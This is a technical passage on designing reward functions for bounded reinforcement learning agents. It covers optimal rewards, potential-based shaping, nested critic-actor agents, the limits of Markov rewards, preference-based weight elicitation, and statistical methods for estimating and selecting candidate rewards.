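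The best reward for a 50,000-step life would thus be a bad choice for a 10,000-step life, because the agent would avoid worms and die before it learned to fish. The best reward also depends on other settings, such as the exploration rate ε. Sorg found that the switch to fishing came at longer lifetimes when ε was higher. One of the six actions is to eat, so during a five-move trip the agent has about an 8% chance of eating its bait by accident with ε = 0.1, and about a 35% chance with ε = 0.5.

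Language models show a similar dependence on the learner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from the scores that a second program, the reward model, gives its answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared such scores with a "ground truth" reward, which plays the part of fitness. They proved that even if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the language model can still learn very slowly when the answers it is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores at the start of training. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

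A less accurate reward model can raise the ground-truth reward faster than a more accurate one if it spreads its scores for the likely answers more widely. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified learner that has one adjustable number per answer and follows exact gradients. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found cases where training on a substitute reward worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. Their theory also shows that the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another.

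### What potential-based shaping can and cannot change

Designers who want to guide an agent without changing its goal often use potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. In the fishing world, Φ could rise as an agent carrying a worm gets closer to the fish. The agent gains for each step in the right direction and pays for each step back.

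Over H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. As H grows, the first term vanishes if Φ is bounded and γ < 1. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping of this form preserves optimal policies, and that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form does so without further assumptions about the environment. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist whose reward included a bonus for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles to keep collecting the bonus, whereas a full circle earns nothing under potential-based shaping.

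For a Q-learning agent, shaping has the same effect as changing its initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives the bonus with one that does not but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value. Given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Adding a constant to every reward in an unending task is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. With enough experience, both agents move toward the policy that the original reward favours.

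Potential-based shaping has no effect on some bounded agents. The agent that searched for a hidden worm planned with its faulty model until the values settled, and therefore found the best policy according to that model. A potential defined on the agent's observations would leave that policy unchanged, so shaping could not have kept the agent from getting stuck. The recency reward, which is not potential-based, prevented this by changing what the agent was trying to do.

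However, shaping can fully correct an agent whose only fault is that it plans too few steps ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, point out that, apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), the sum above adds γᴴΦ(s_H) to the value of each plan. A chess program does the same when it stops looking ahead and estimates how good the final position is. If Φ equals the true value of each state under the best policy, an accurate planner that looks one step ahead behaves optimally. Shaping with this Φ would therefore have been a better remedy for shallow planning in the corridors than the recency reward, but the recency reward did not require anyone to know the true values.

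Many planners also make errors because, to save time, they simulate only a sample of possible futures. A good route can then look bad because a few simulations went wrong. Shaping can't correct such an error between two routes with the same length, start and end, because it adds the same total to both, whereas a general reward can treat them differently.

Sorg and colleagues tested the difference in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits that sent the agent back to the start. One planner sampled only two outcomes for each action it considered. With general rewards, which have a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, it behaved near-optimally at each planning depth. Shaping rewards did worse at each depth. Even with the true values as Φ, the planner performed worse looking three steps ahead than one, because a deeper search accumulated more sampling error. The results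 were similar for UCT, a widely used planner that concentrates its simulations on promising actions.

### Is the search worth its cost?

None of these comparisons counts the computation used to search for the reward. A designer who uses hours of computing time to find a reward might have done better to use that time for deeper planning with the fitness-based reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, addressed this objection by distinguishing two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward gives a bounded agent higher fitness than the fitness-based reward does, regardless of how much computation it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that an agent that does its own search, with that search counted toward a fixed computation limit, beats the best conventional agent under the same limit. Weak mitigation can still be useful in practice if the designer searches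 once and then uses the reward for a long time.

To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents from two nested parts. The outer part, the critic, chooses a reward function, and the inner part, the actor, plans under that reward function and chooses an action. The critic then observes how much the action contributed to fitness and uses this to choose later reward functions. Both parts run during a single lifetime, so time spent on bad reward functions lowers the agent's score.

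One kind of critic tries rewards from a finite list. It keeps each one for a while before judging it, because a reward's effects can take many steps to appear. Another kind gradually adjusts the weights in whichever direction seems to raise fitness. The researchers measured processor time per decision and gave conventional and nested agents the same limit. A nested agent can do less planning within that limit because its critic uses some of the time.

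In a small foraging world, the actor planned 3 to 11 steps ahead. The critic could put weight on places the agent had not visited recently, actions it had rarely tried, and the distance to the food. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the nested agents achieved higher fitness over 20,000 steps than the conventional agent. With more time, the conventional agent did better, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally. The exact threshold depends on the computer, but the pattern agrees with the earlier finding that a separate reward stops helping once the agent can plan far enough.

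The distance feature gave the nested agents a hint that the conventional agent did not have, so some of their advantage may have come from the designer's knowledge. A larger foraging experiment, in which the actor used UCT, replaced this feature with a measure of the errors in the agent's model. The nested agents still did better when they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents also had to learn their model of the world, the nested agents did better at every time limit tested.

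Nesting did not always work. In a simulated taxi task, a critic that looked for one good reward performed poorly, because no single reward on its list was useful throughout a trip. A critic that chose a different reward for each situation beat the conventional agent when decisions had to be made in less than about 4 milliseconds. This second critic also performed poorly when the actor had to learn its model, possibly because the same reward kept producing different behaviour as the model changed.

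The largest test was the board game Othello, on a 6 × 6 board and the standard 8 × 8 one. The features recorded which player held each square, and the critic adjusted their weights over 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. A nested agent could need nearly twice as long per move as a conventional agent with the same planning settings, but it still scored higher when both had the same time per move, even though it planned less. The test limited only computing time per move, so these results favour nesting when an agent can play thousands of games. They don't show whether nesting would help an agent that can play only a few.

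## Which features should the reward contain?

The designer has to choose the features before searching over their weights. Adding a feature cannot lower the best fitness available in the space, because the designer can give it a weight of zero, but it does enlarge the space. In the fishing world, three weights with 39 possible values each gave 59,319 candidates. A fourth weight with 39 values would raise this to about 2.3 million, and a fifth to about 90 million. With a fixed computing budget, the designer would have to skip more candidates or test each one in fewer lifetimes, so searching the larger space could easily produce a worse reward.

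Leaving a feature out can do more harm. With eating as the only feature, the designer of the hidden-worm agent could have rewarded, punished or ignored eating. Ignoring it gave about 61 worms per lifetime, compared with 409 once the designer could also reward recency. Searching every possible weight for eating would not have revealed the missing feature.

Features can also be so detailed that they leave the agent nothing to work out. Sorg describes a reward of 0 for taking the action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for taking any other. An agent that looks one step ahead will follow that policy even if its model of the world is wrong. A table with one weight for every state and action can represent such a reward for any fixed policy, but searching it amounts to searching for the policy directly. By contrast, a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere needs only one feature and leaves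 the agent to work out the whole route. Most useful features lie between these extremes, and Sorg lists choosing among them as an open problem.

A computer could in principle choose both the features and the weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this for the related task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Each term of the reward is then an unknown weight times an unknown feature value, which makes the problem bilinear. Such problems are generally NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

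### When two conditions interact

In another gridworld from Singh and colleagues, an agent raises its fitness only by eating, but it cannot eat while it is thirsty. The best reward they found depends on both hunger and thirst.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Let N be 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 when it is not thirsty and 0 otherwise. The four values then fit into one formula:

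r = −0.05 + 1.05N + 0.04T − 0.54NT

Without the last term, an agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty would get −0.05 + 1.05 + 0.04 = 1.04 instead of 0.5. Changing the other weights cannot fix this, because in a plain sum T always changes the reward by the same amount. With the last term, T adds 0.04 when the agent is hungry and subtracts 0.5 when it is not.

The reward is still linear in the weights, because the product NT is just another feature. With two conditions, the formula has four weights, the same as the table, unless the designer drops a term. With ten yes-or-no conditions, a full table has 1,024 weights, while a weighted sum of the conditions plus a constant has 11, and adding every product of two conditions brings this to 56. The smaller spaces are much easier to search, but they exclude any reward that depends on three conditions at once.

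The product term may not matter much in this world. Each meal relieves the agent's hunger for only one step, and Singh and colleagues considered those steps rare enough to ignore when they analysed the penalty for thirst. Most of the benefit may come from the difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states, which a plain sum can express.

Their boxes gridworld also produced a reward in which hunger interacted with the number of open boxes. When food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, the best reward function gave an agent that had just eaten 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave a hungry agent −0.05 in either case.

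### Features of the agent itself

Features such as hunger, thirst and open boxes describe the agent's body and surroundings. Sorg and colleagues also tried features that describe how well the agent understands its world. They built two small gridworlds in which the agent's model was bound to be wrong in one place.

In the first, Dark Room, a worm lies in the top-right or bottom-right corner, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears in the other corner. A dark room in the centre covers two squares that look identical to the agent. The agent learns its model by counting and plans as far ahead as it needs to, but it predicts its next location only from its current observed location and its action, which is not enough in the dark. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, while its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on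 the other side.

The second world, Windy, has a fan in the bottom-middle square that blows away from the worm. An action there fails 95% of the time, and when it does, the agent moves in the direction of the wind. The agent's model assumes that the worm's location doesn't affect where the agent moves, so it cannot represent a wind whose direction depends on that location. With the fitness-based reward, the agent tried to push past the fan, although walking the long way round was quicker.

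The candidate rewards for both worlds had three features:

r = w_F φ_F + w_δ φ_δ + w_n φ_n

The first feature, φ_F, is 1 when the agent has just eaten. The second, φ_δ, measures recent errors in the model. If the model assigned probability p to an outcome, the error is 1 − p when the outcome happens and −p when it does not. The agent keeps a running average of these errors, moving it a tenth of the way toward each new error. It then squares the averages and takes the mean of the squares over the three parts of the model, which predict the agent's location, the worm's location and the agent's hunger.

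Averaging the errors before squaring them helps distinguish a wrong model from randomness in the world. In both worlds, an ordinary move fails 10% of the time. If the model correctly predicts a 0.1 probability of failure, the error is 0.9 in a tenth of cases and −0.1 in the rest, which averages to zero. The running average still fluctuates a little, but a persistent mistake in the model moves it much further from zero.

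The third feature, φ_n, rewards novelty. It is roughly 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this situation, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 after one try and to 0.1 after nine. Sorg and colleagues added it because every model starts out bad, and an agent that avoided errors from the beginning might never learn a better model. According to Sorg, Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus of this form makes an agent approximate an ideal Bayesian learner.

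The researchers searched for the best weights in each world and measured worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. They also tested each world's weights in the other world, along with a rounded version.

| Reward | w_F | w_δ | w_n | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
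| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trap | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best weights made the agent about 6.5 times as productive as the fitness-based reward did in Dark Room and 2.4 times as productive in Windy. The rounded weights reached 99% of the comparison agent's rate in Dark Room and 97% in Windy. The Dark Room comparison is a little generous, because the true optimum may be higher than 0.0903. Sorg points out in his thesis that an agent able to remember which half of the room it was in would probably walk straight through.

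The weights transferred because none of the features is specific to a dark room or a fan. A penalty for standing in the centre of the grid could have worked in Dark Room, but it would not have helped with the fan at the bottom of Windy. The model-error feature identified the trouble spot in each world without the designer having to specify it. However, it makes the reward depend on the kind of agent. A Q-learning agent has no model whose errors it could measure, and an agent with a better model would have less to avoid.

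Sorg and colleagues call the transfer result small and preliminary. Both worlds are tiny, and the designers put a trap on the short route in each and left a longer route open. If the only way to the food had led through the dark room, a strong penalty for model error might have kept the agent from eating at all.

### Changing the weights with the task

Even a general feature may need different weights in different tasks. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) studied an agent that faced many tasks in a row in a maze of three corridors with food and a shelter. The shelter broke with probability 0.1 at each step and stayed broken until the agent came back to repair it. Each task had its own bonus for eating and its own penalty for every step with a broken shelter. The researchers added one recency feature to this task reward. The feature was high when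 the agent had not visited its current square recently.

They looked for the best recency weight for each of 100 combinations of bonus and cost. When food mattered more, the best weight was between 0.30 and 0.90, which encouraged the agent to explore. When the shelter mattered more, it was between −1 and −0.58, which encouraged the agent to stay put. None of the best weights was near zero, so a single compromise weight would have suited few tasks.

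The agent therefore learned a map from tasks to weights. During each task, a gradient method adjusted the weight, and at the end the agent stored the result with the task's bonus and cost. It started the next task with an average of its stored weights, in which those from similar tasks counted more. After 50 tasks, the map had roughly the right pattern, but it had smoothed over the sudden change of sign, and its weights ranged only from −0.30 to 0.47.

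Even this blurred map helped the agent. Guo and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks and compared the agent with three others. One used only the task reward, one restarted its adjustment of the weight in each task, and one carried over the weight from the previous task. The agent with the map did best whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average, and it still did best when the researchers counted the computing time the map required. Carrying over the weight worked better than restarting in the shortest tasks but worse in the longest.

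In a second test, the agents were routers that sent packets through a simulated network. The reward had one feature for each pairing of a packet's destination with an action, which was enough to express any routing policy. The tasks differed in how much delays, lost packets and power use mattered, in where the packets were going, or in both. The agents that used a map did best in all three cases. A competing method that reused old policies came second when only the importance of the goals changed, the case it was designed for.

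### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, whatever features the designer chooses. In one version of the result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse.

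Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press a different colour in each. Two policies are acceptable: red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both colours are best choices in both rooms, so pressing red everywhere is also optimal. No Markov reward can therefore make only the two acceptable policies optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is just the agent's square.

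Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from one of them in a single action, they calculate the expected discounted visits to each state. These visits are the feature expectations μ of a table of rewards, so each policy's value is linear in the weights. A standard linear program then either finds weights that rank the acceptable policies above all others or shows that there are none. They applied the test to random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

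This limit is less restrictive for a reward search than it sounds, because the designer needs only one good behaviour. A Markov reward can easily favour red in the first room and blue in the second. The theorem rules out a reward that treats all acceptable policies as equally good and all others as worse. It also assumes an exact optimiser and does not cover how rewards affect learning.

They also show that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for a search that averages over environments, because when no single reward works, the designer has to accept a compromise or use features beyond the current state and action.

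The fitness measure may also have no equivalent Markov reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express each of several kinds of task. When a designer has several reward totals to balance, a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the totals. For example, if fitness were the smaller of the food total and the water total, no weights on food and water would reproduce it.

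### What history features change

A feature that records whether the agent has repeated its last move makes it easy to reward moving in one direction. To keep the reward Markov, the state has to include the agent's last move as well as its square. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on planning, gives an algorithm that automatically adds the necessary history to the state for a class of history-dependent rewards.

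Current work uses reward machines for the same purpose. A reward machine is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them when certain events happen. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent earns 1 at the end of a mining task if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The machine's state records which metal the agent collected, so an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the environment's state and the machine's state as one combined state. But the designer still has to define the events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without a suitable rule for labelling them, a reward machine cannot express even some Markov tasks.

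Abel and colleagues left general history rewards out of their analysis because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With five actions, there are almost ten million sequences of ten actions. A well-chosen feature avoids this by keeping only a small part of the history. To calculate recency, for instance, the agent only needs to store when it last took each action in each state.

The agent may also fail to anticipate how a history feature will change. The hidden-worm agent did not include recency in its state. At each step it recalculated the recency rewards and planned as if they would stay fixed, even though visiting a square would lower that square's reward. This was a mistake by the standard of exact planning, but the changing rewards let a planner without memory act on its past.

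### From stated objectives to features

Sorg and colleagues chose their features based on what their agents were likely to get wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) instead starts from what the designer wants and describes a three-step process that non-experts could follow.

The designer first lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until only the basic objectives are left. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, while avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, its cost in dollars, or the peak acceleration.

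The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which others and gives each variable a cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose passengers' discomfort costs 5 to measure, and its only causes are hard braking and sharp turns, which cost 1 each. The designer can then cover discomfort at a cost of 2 by selecting both causes. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cover with the lowest total cost is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

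Even if the features include a variable's causes, a weighted sum of them may not approximate the variable well. If braking during a turn is much worse than braking and turning separately, the reward needs a term for their product, as it did for hunger and thirst. Some of the suggested measurements also require memory. For example, peak acceleration depends on the whole trip, so an agent rewarded at every step has to keep track of the highest acceleration so far.

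The third step finds the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of outcomes. Suppose the features are minutes saved and dollars saved. If both weights are positive, the direction of w is between 0° and 90°. The first question might be whether the person would pay $10 to arrive 10 minutes sooner. A yes means w₁ ≥ w₂, so the angle is at most 45°. The next question might be whether they would pay $10 to arrive about 4 minutes sooner, which splits the remaining range at 22.5°. After ten answers, the range is less than a tenth of a degree wide.

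With more features, the possible weights form a region in a higher-dimensional space, and each answer cuts away part of it. Established cutting-plane methods choose questions whose cuts pass through the middle of the region. They need on the order of n log κ answers for n features, where κ increases with n and with the precision the designer wants. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of features, while the number of points in a grid of weights grows exponentially.

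This efficiency is a large part of Shi and Knox's case for linear rewards, because the cuts are flat only if the reward is linear in w. They add that linear rewards are easier to interpret and are compatible with successor features. They also cite Ng and Russell's (2000) argument that linear rewards keep computation feasible and are generally sufficient, since the features can capture anything nonlinear. That argument holds only if the designer finds the right nonlinear features, and the three steps offer little help in finding features that are products.

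The evidence consists of proofs and worked examples, with no experiments on people or agents. The bound on the number of questions assumes that every answer is correct. Because the method never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, it cannot detect a mistake. If the true angle is 60° and the person wrongly answers yes to the first question, later answers will make the estimate converge to 45°.

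*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) allows for mistakes by treating each answer as evidence that makes some weights more probable than others. The robot first watches demonstrations and sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the second, and assumes that weights in the third are near zero. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features and, in an explanation, asks the person to focus on them too.

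In simulations of a robot arm, the method had four relevant features and four distractors in each of two scenes. When the robot could ask only a few questions, the method beat a standard way of choosing them by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the sorting and the explanations each improved the recovered reward significantly. An unnecessary feature can thus waste a person's answers unless the method can rule it out, much as it wastes trials in a search over fitness.

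### Preferences and fitness call for different weights

Fitting weights to preferences and searching on fitness have different goals, even if both use the same features. Preference fitting looks for weights that rank histories as the person would, and it doesn't require running the agent that will use the reward. A fitness search looks for weights that lead a particular agent to produce good histories, even if they would rank other histories incorrectly.

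If someone who cared only about worms eaten compared pairs of histories from the hidden-worm world, a preference method with features for eating and recency would settle on w = (1, 0). Those weights would accurately describe what the person wanted, but they left the agent stuck after its first meal. The weights from the fitness search give so much credit for variety that they would rank many pairs of histories incorrectly, yet the agent that used them ate far more.

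A designer who cannot write down a fitness measure could estimate one from a person's preferences, then search for the reward that helps the agent score well on it. The estimate needs features that capture whatever the person cares about. The search may also need features such as recency or model error, which matter only because of the agent's limitations.

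## How is the fitness of a candidate reward estimated?

For each weight vector w that a fitness search tests, the designer runs the agent many times with the reward w·φ and averages its fitness. This average estimates J(w), the agent's expected fitness under that reward, and has some random error.

### Averaging over sampled lifetimes

Singh and colleagues used the following procedure for each candidate reward in their Q-learning experiments:

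1. Fix the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε.
2. Draw an environment at random. In the boxes world, this decides which two of the four corners contain boxes.
3. Reset the agent, filling its table with random Q-values between −0.001 and 0.001.
4. Run the agent for one lifetime under the candidate reward.
5. Score the resulting history with F.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N scores, and average them.

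The result is a Monte Carlo estimate, Ĵ(w) = (F(h₁) + … + F(h_N))/N. Its expected value is J(w) for any N. This depends on the reset in step 3, because an agent that kept its table would start each lifetime with knowledge from the one before.

The typical size of the error is the standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of fitness across lifetimes. The boxes and foraging experiments used N = 200 sampled environments, which gives a standard error of about 0.07s. Halving it requires four times as many lifetimes.

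It is easy to confuse s with the standard error. For the agent that foraged for a hidden worm, Singh and colleagues report 408.70 ± 13.685 worms with the best reward and 1.086 ± 0.037 with the fitness-based one, describing the second number in each pair as a standard deviation over 200 environments. But 0.037 cannot be the standard deviation of single lifetimes, because agents eat whole worms, and a whole number that averages 1.086 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.28. The second numbers are more likely standard errors. If 13.685 is a standard error, then s is about 194 worms, so agents with the same reward ate very different numbers of worms. The best reward's lead over random movement, which yielded 61 worms, would still be about 25 standard errors.

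### Tuning the agent for each candidate

Step 1 does not specify α and ε. Singh and colleagues ran the whole procedure for every pair of values on a coarse grid and scored each candidate by its highest average. This is fairer than using one pair throughout, because the best values differ between rewards. For example, a small penalty for hunger already makes a Q-learning agent try new actions, so that agent may need fewer random ones. They tuned α and ε for the fitness-based reward in the same way, so a bad choice of either is unlikely to explain why it performed worse.

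However, the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the true value. If the grid has nine pairs and a candidate does equally well with all of them, the highest of its nine independent averages will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. A candidate that does well with only one pair gets almost no boost, so the procedure slightly favours rewards that work well with many pairs. The designer can avoid this bias by choosing the pair with one batch of lifetimes and scoring the candidate with another.

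### Why the winner's score is too high

The same effect is larger across candidates, because there are many more of them. Suppose n candidates are equally good and their estimates have normally distributed errors. Let Zᵢ be the error of candidate i, measured in standard errors, and let M be the largest of these errors. For any t > 0,

exp(t 𝔼[M]) ≤ 𝔼[exp(tM)] ≤ Σ 𝔼[exp(tZᵢ)] = n exp(t²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential curve bends upward. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is no larger than their sum, and the third is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives 𝔼[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), so

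𝔼[M] ≤ √(2 ln n)

For the 54,000 candidates in the boxes experiment, the bound is 4.7 standard errors, which is about a third of s when N = 200. If the errors are independent, the actual average is about 4.2 standard errors. The bound grows slowly with n. It is already 4.0 standard errors for the 3,240 candidates in the world with food and water.

This calculation assumes that all the candidates are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one is selected and only the reported score is misleading. If one candidate is much better than the rest, it is selected regardless of luck and its score is barely inflated. Luck can lead to a worse candidate being selected when many slightly inferior candidates compete with a few good ones.

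Selection also weakens significance tests. Singh and colleagues report that the differences between types of reward were significant at p < 10⁻⁵ in paired t tests. A candidate with no real advantage would reach that level by chance about once in 100,000 tries, so a search over 54,000 candidates has a fair chance of finding one that does. A p-value just below 10⁻⁵ would therefore be weak evidence if it came from the same lifetimes used to pick the winner.

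### Fresh lifetimes and shared seeds

The simplest remedy is to run the leading candidates again. Testing 54,000 candidates for 200 lifetimes each takes 10.8 million lifetimes, and giving the best 100 another 2,000 each adds less than 2% to that total. The luck that put them in the top 100 does not carry over to the new lifetimes. Choosing the best of the 100 on the new averages brings back some bias, but at most about 0.07s instead of 0.33s. Running the winner alone for a final batch of new lifetimes gives an unbiased score to report.

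The designer can also make comparisons more precise by using the same seeds for every candidate. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If two candidates face the same 200 environments, an easy environment helps both and largely cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of the average difference is

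2s²(1 − ρ)/N

where ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' scores in matching lifetimes. To detect a difference of 0.1s at two standard errors, the designer needs 800 lifetimes per candidate if ρ = 0, but only 80 if ρ = 0.9.

Sharing a seed does not guarantee a high correlation. If one sequence of random numbers supplies every chance event, two agents that behave differently will soon use the same number for different events. In the hidden-worm world, the designer could reserve a separate sequence for the worms' locations, so that the tenth worm lies in the same corridor for both agents. The boxes world has only six possible layouts, so the designer could use a simpler method and run each layout equally often, which removes the chance variation in layouts.

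Strens and Moore (2002), in *Policy Search Using Paired Comparisons*, studied these ideas in searches over policies. They tested Pegasus (Ng and Jordan, 2000), which evaluates every policy with the same starting states and random number sequences. This removes the randomness from the score, making it easier to maximise. On a standard car-driving problem and a harder pursuit problem, paired tests improved the search, but Pegasus overfitted by finding policies that suited those particular sequences. A search that gives every candidate the same single seed, as some evolutionary searches do, is especially prone to this overfitting. Testing the finalists with new seeds reveals it.

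### Dropping weak candidates early

Giving every candidate 200 lifetimes wastes most of them on rewards that already look poor after ten. Strens and Moore found that adapting the number of trials to each comparison made learning faster. Racing adapts the number of trials for many candidates at once. After each round of trials, it calculates a range of plausible values for each candidate's true fitness and drops any candidate whose whole range lies below the leader's.

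One way to calculate the range is Hoeffding's inequality. If every fitness score lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of N scores is within

(b − a) √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the true value. This makes few assumptions, but it is very cautious. Suppose the designer races 54,000 candidates and accepts a 5% chance that any range is wrong. After 200 lifetimes, each range still extends 0.19(b − a) either side of the average, so a candidate can trail the leader by 38% of the whole fitness scale and survive. Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the observed spread of the scores. They become much narrower when the scores vary little, provided N is large enough.

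In *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel added both kinds of race to an evolutionary search over policies. The search needed only a good enough ranking of the candidates, so the races stopped testing once the ranking was clear, which made learning faster and more robust. The same approach would work for rewards, with whole lifetimes in place of episodes.

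Successive halving is cruder and easier to budget. The designer starts with 1,024 candidates, runs 8 lifetimes for each, and drops the worse half. Each later round doubles the number of new lifetimes per survivor and again drops the worse half. Every round therefore uses 8,192 lifetimes, so ten rounds use 81,920, compared with 204,800 for testing every candidate 200 times. The last two candidates end up with more than 8,000 lifetimes each.

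A good candidate is most likely to be eliminated by mistake in the first round, when the standard error is 0.35s. If one candidate is better than all the others by 0.5s and the others tie, it has about an 8% chance of ranking in the worse half and being eliminated. Starting with 16 lifetimes per candidate would reduce this chance to about 2% but double the total compute.

### Luck in the environment, the training and the test

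Unlike the optimal reward experiments, which score an agent's whole life, current work on robots usually trains a policy first and then scores it in separate test episodes. Chance can then enter through the environment, through the training run and through the test. With n_E environments, n_L training runs in each and n_V test episodes for each trained policy, the variance of the average is

σ_E²/n_E + σ_L²/(n_E n_L) + σ_V²/(n_E n_L n_V)

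where σ_E, σ_L and σ_V are the standard deviations that each source contributes. More test episodes shrink only the last term. Suppose a reward produces policies that succeed about half the time in a single environment, and that success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. One training run with 100 test episodes has a standard error of about 0.21. Increasing the test to 10,000 episodes barely helps, giving 0.20, whereas two training runs with 50 episodes each give 0.15.

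Training usually takes the most compute, so designers often train only once per candidate. In the main comparisons in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each search trained one policy per candidate, so a lucky training run could decide which reward won. Each search then retrained a policy with the reward it returned, which gives a fresh estimate of that reward's fitness. None of these precautions helps if F itself is wrong.

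The designer must also decide which version of a policy to test, because performance can fall as well as rise during training. Researchers commonly report either the final policy or the best of the checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that on standard simulated control tasks, both choices could be much worse than the best policy produced during training. They recommend using separate validation tests to choose the policy, within a limit on computation, because scores from the training data tend to overstate performance.

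Taking the highest fitness over many checkpoints also biases the estimate upward. With 20 checkpoints for each of 80 candidates, the search reports the best of 1,600 noisy scores. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested scoring each candidate at the checkpoint that earned the most reward under that candidate instead. This largely avoids choosing a checkpoint because its fitness score happened to be high, and it was one of four design choices, out of 30 tested, that clearly helped.

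### Shorter lifetimes and partial training

Shortening each test also saves computation, but it favours rewards whose benefits appear early. When Singh and colleagues put food in the boxes only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, a 10,000-step test would have given every candidate a fitness of zero, including the reward that taught agents to open boxes before there was anything to eat. In the fishing world, a reward for eating worms would have scored best in a 10,000-step test, even for an agent whose life lasted 50,000 steps.

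*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does not fix the length of the test in advance. It keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward. In each round, a selection rule picks one candidate, and the program trains its policy for a hundredth of a full training run and measures its fitness. The program saves the policy so that training can resume if the rule picks that candidate again. The candidates could be weighted sums with randomly drawn weights, although the experiments used reward code written by the language model GPT-4.

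On six simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with giving every candidate the same amount of training. With a budget of 15 full training runs, their method achieved 56% higher task reward on average. The best selection rule, D³RB, estimates each candidate's total shortfall in performance so far relative to the best policy, and allocates training to balance these shortfalls. A poor candidate therefore stops receiving training after a while, but one that improves slowly at first has some chance to recover.

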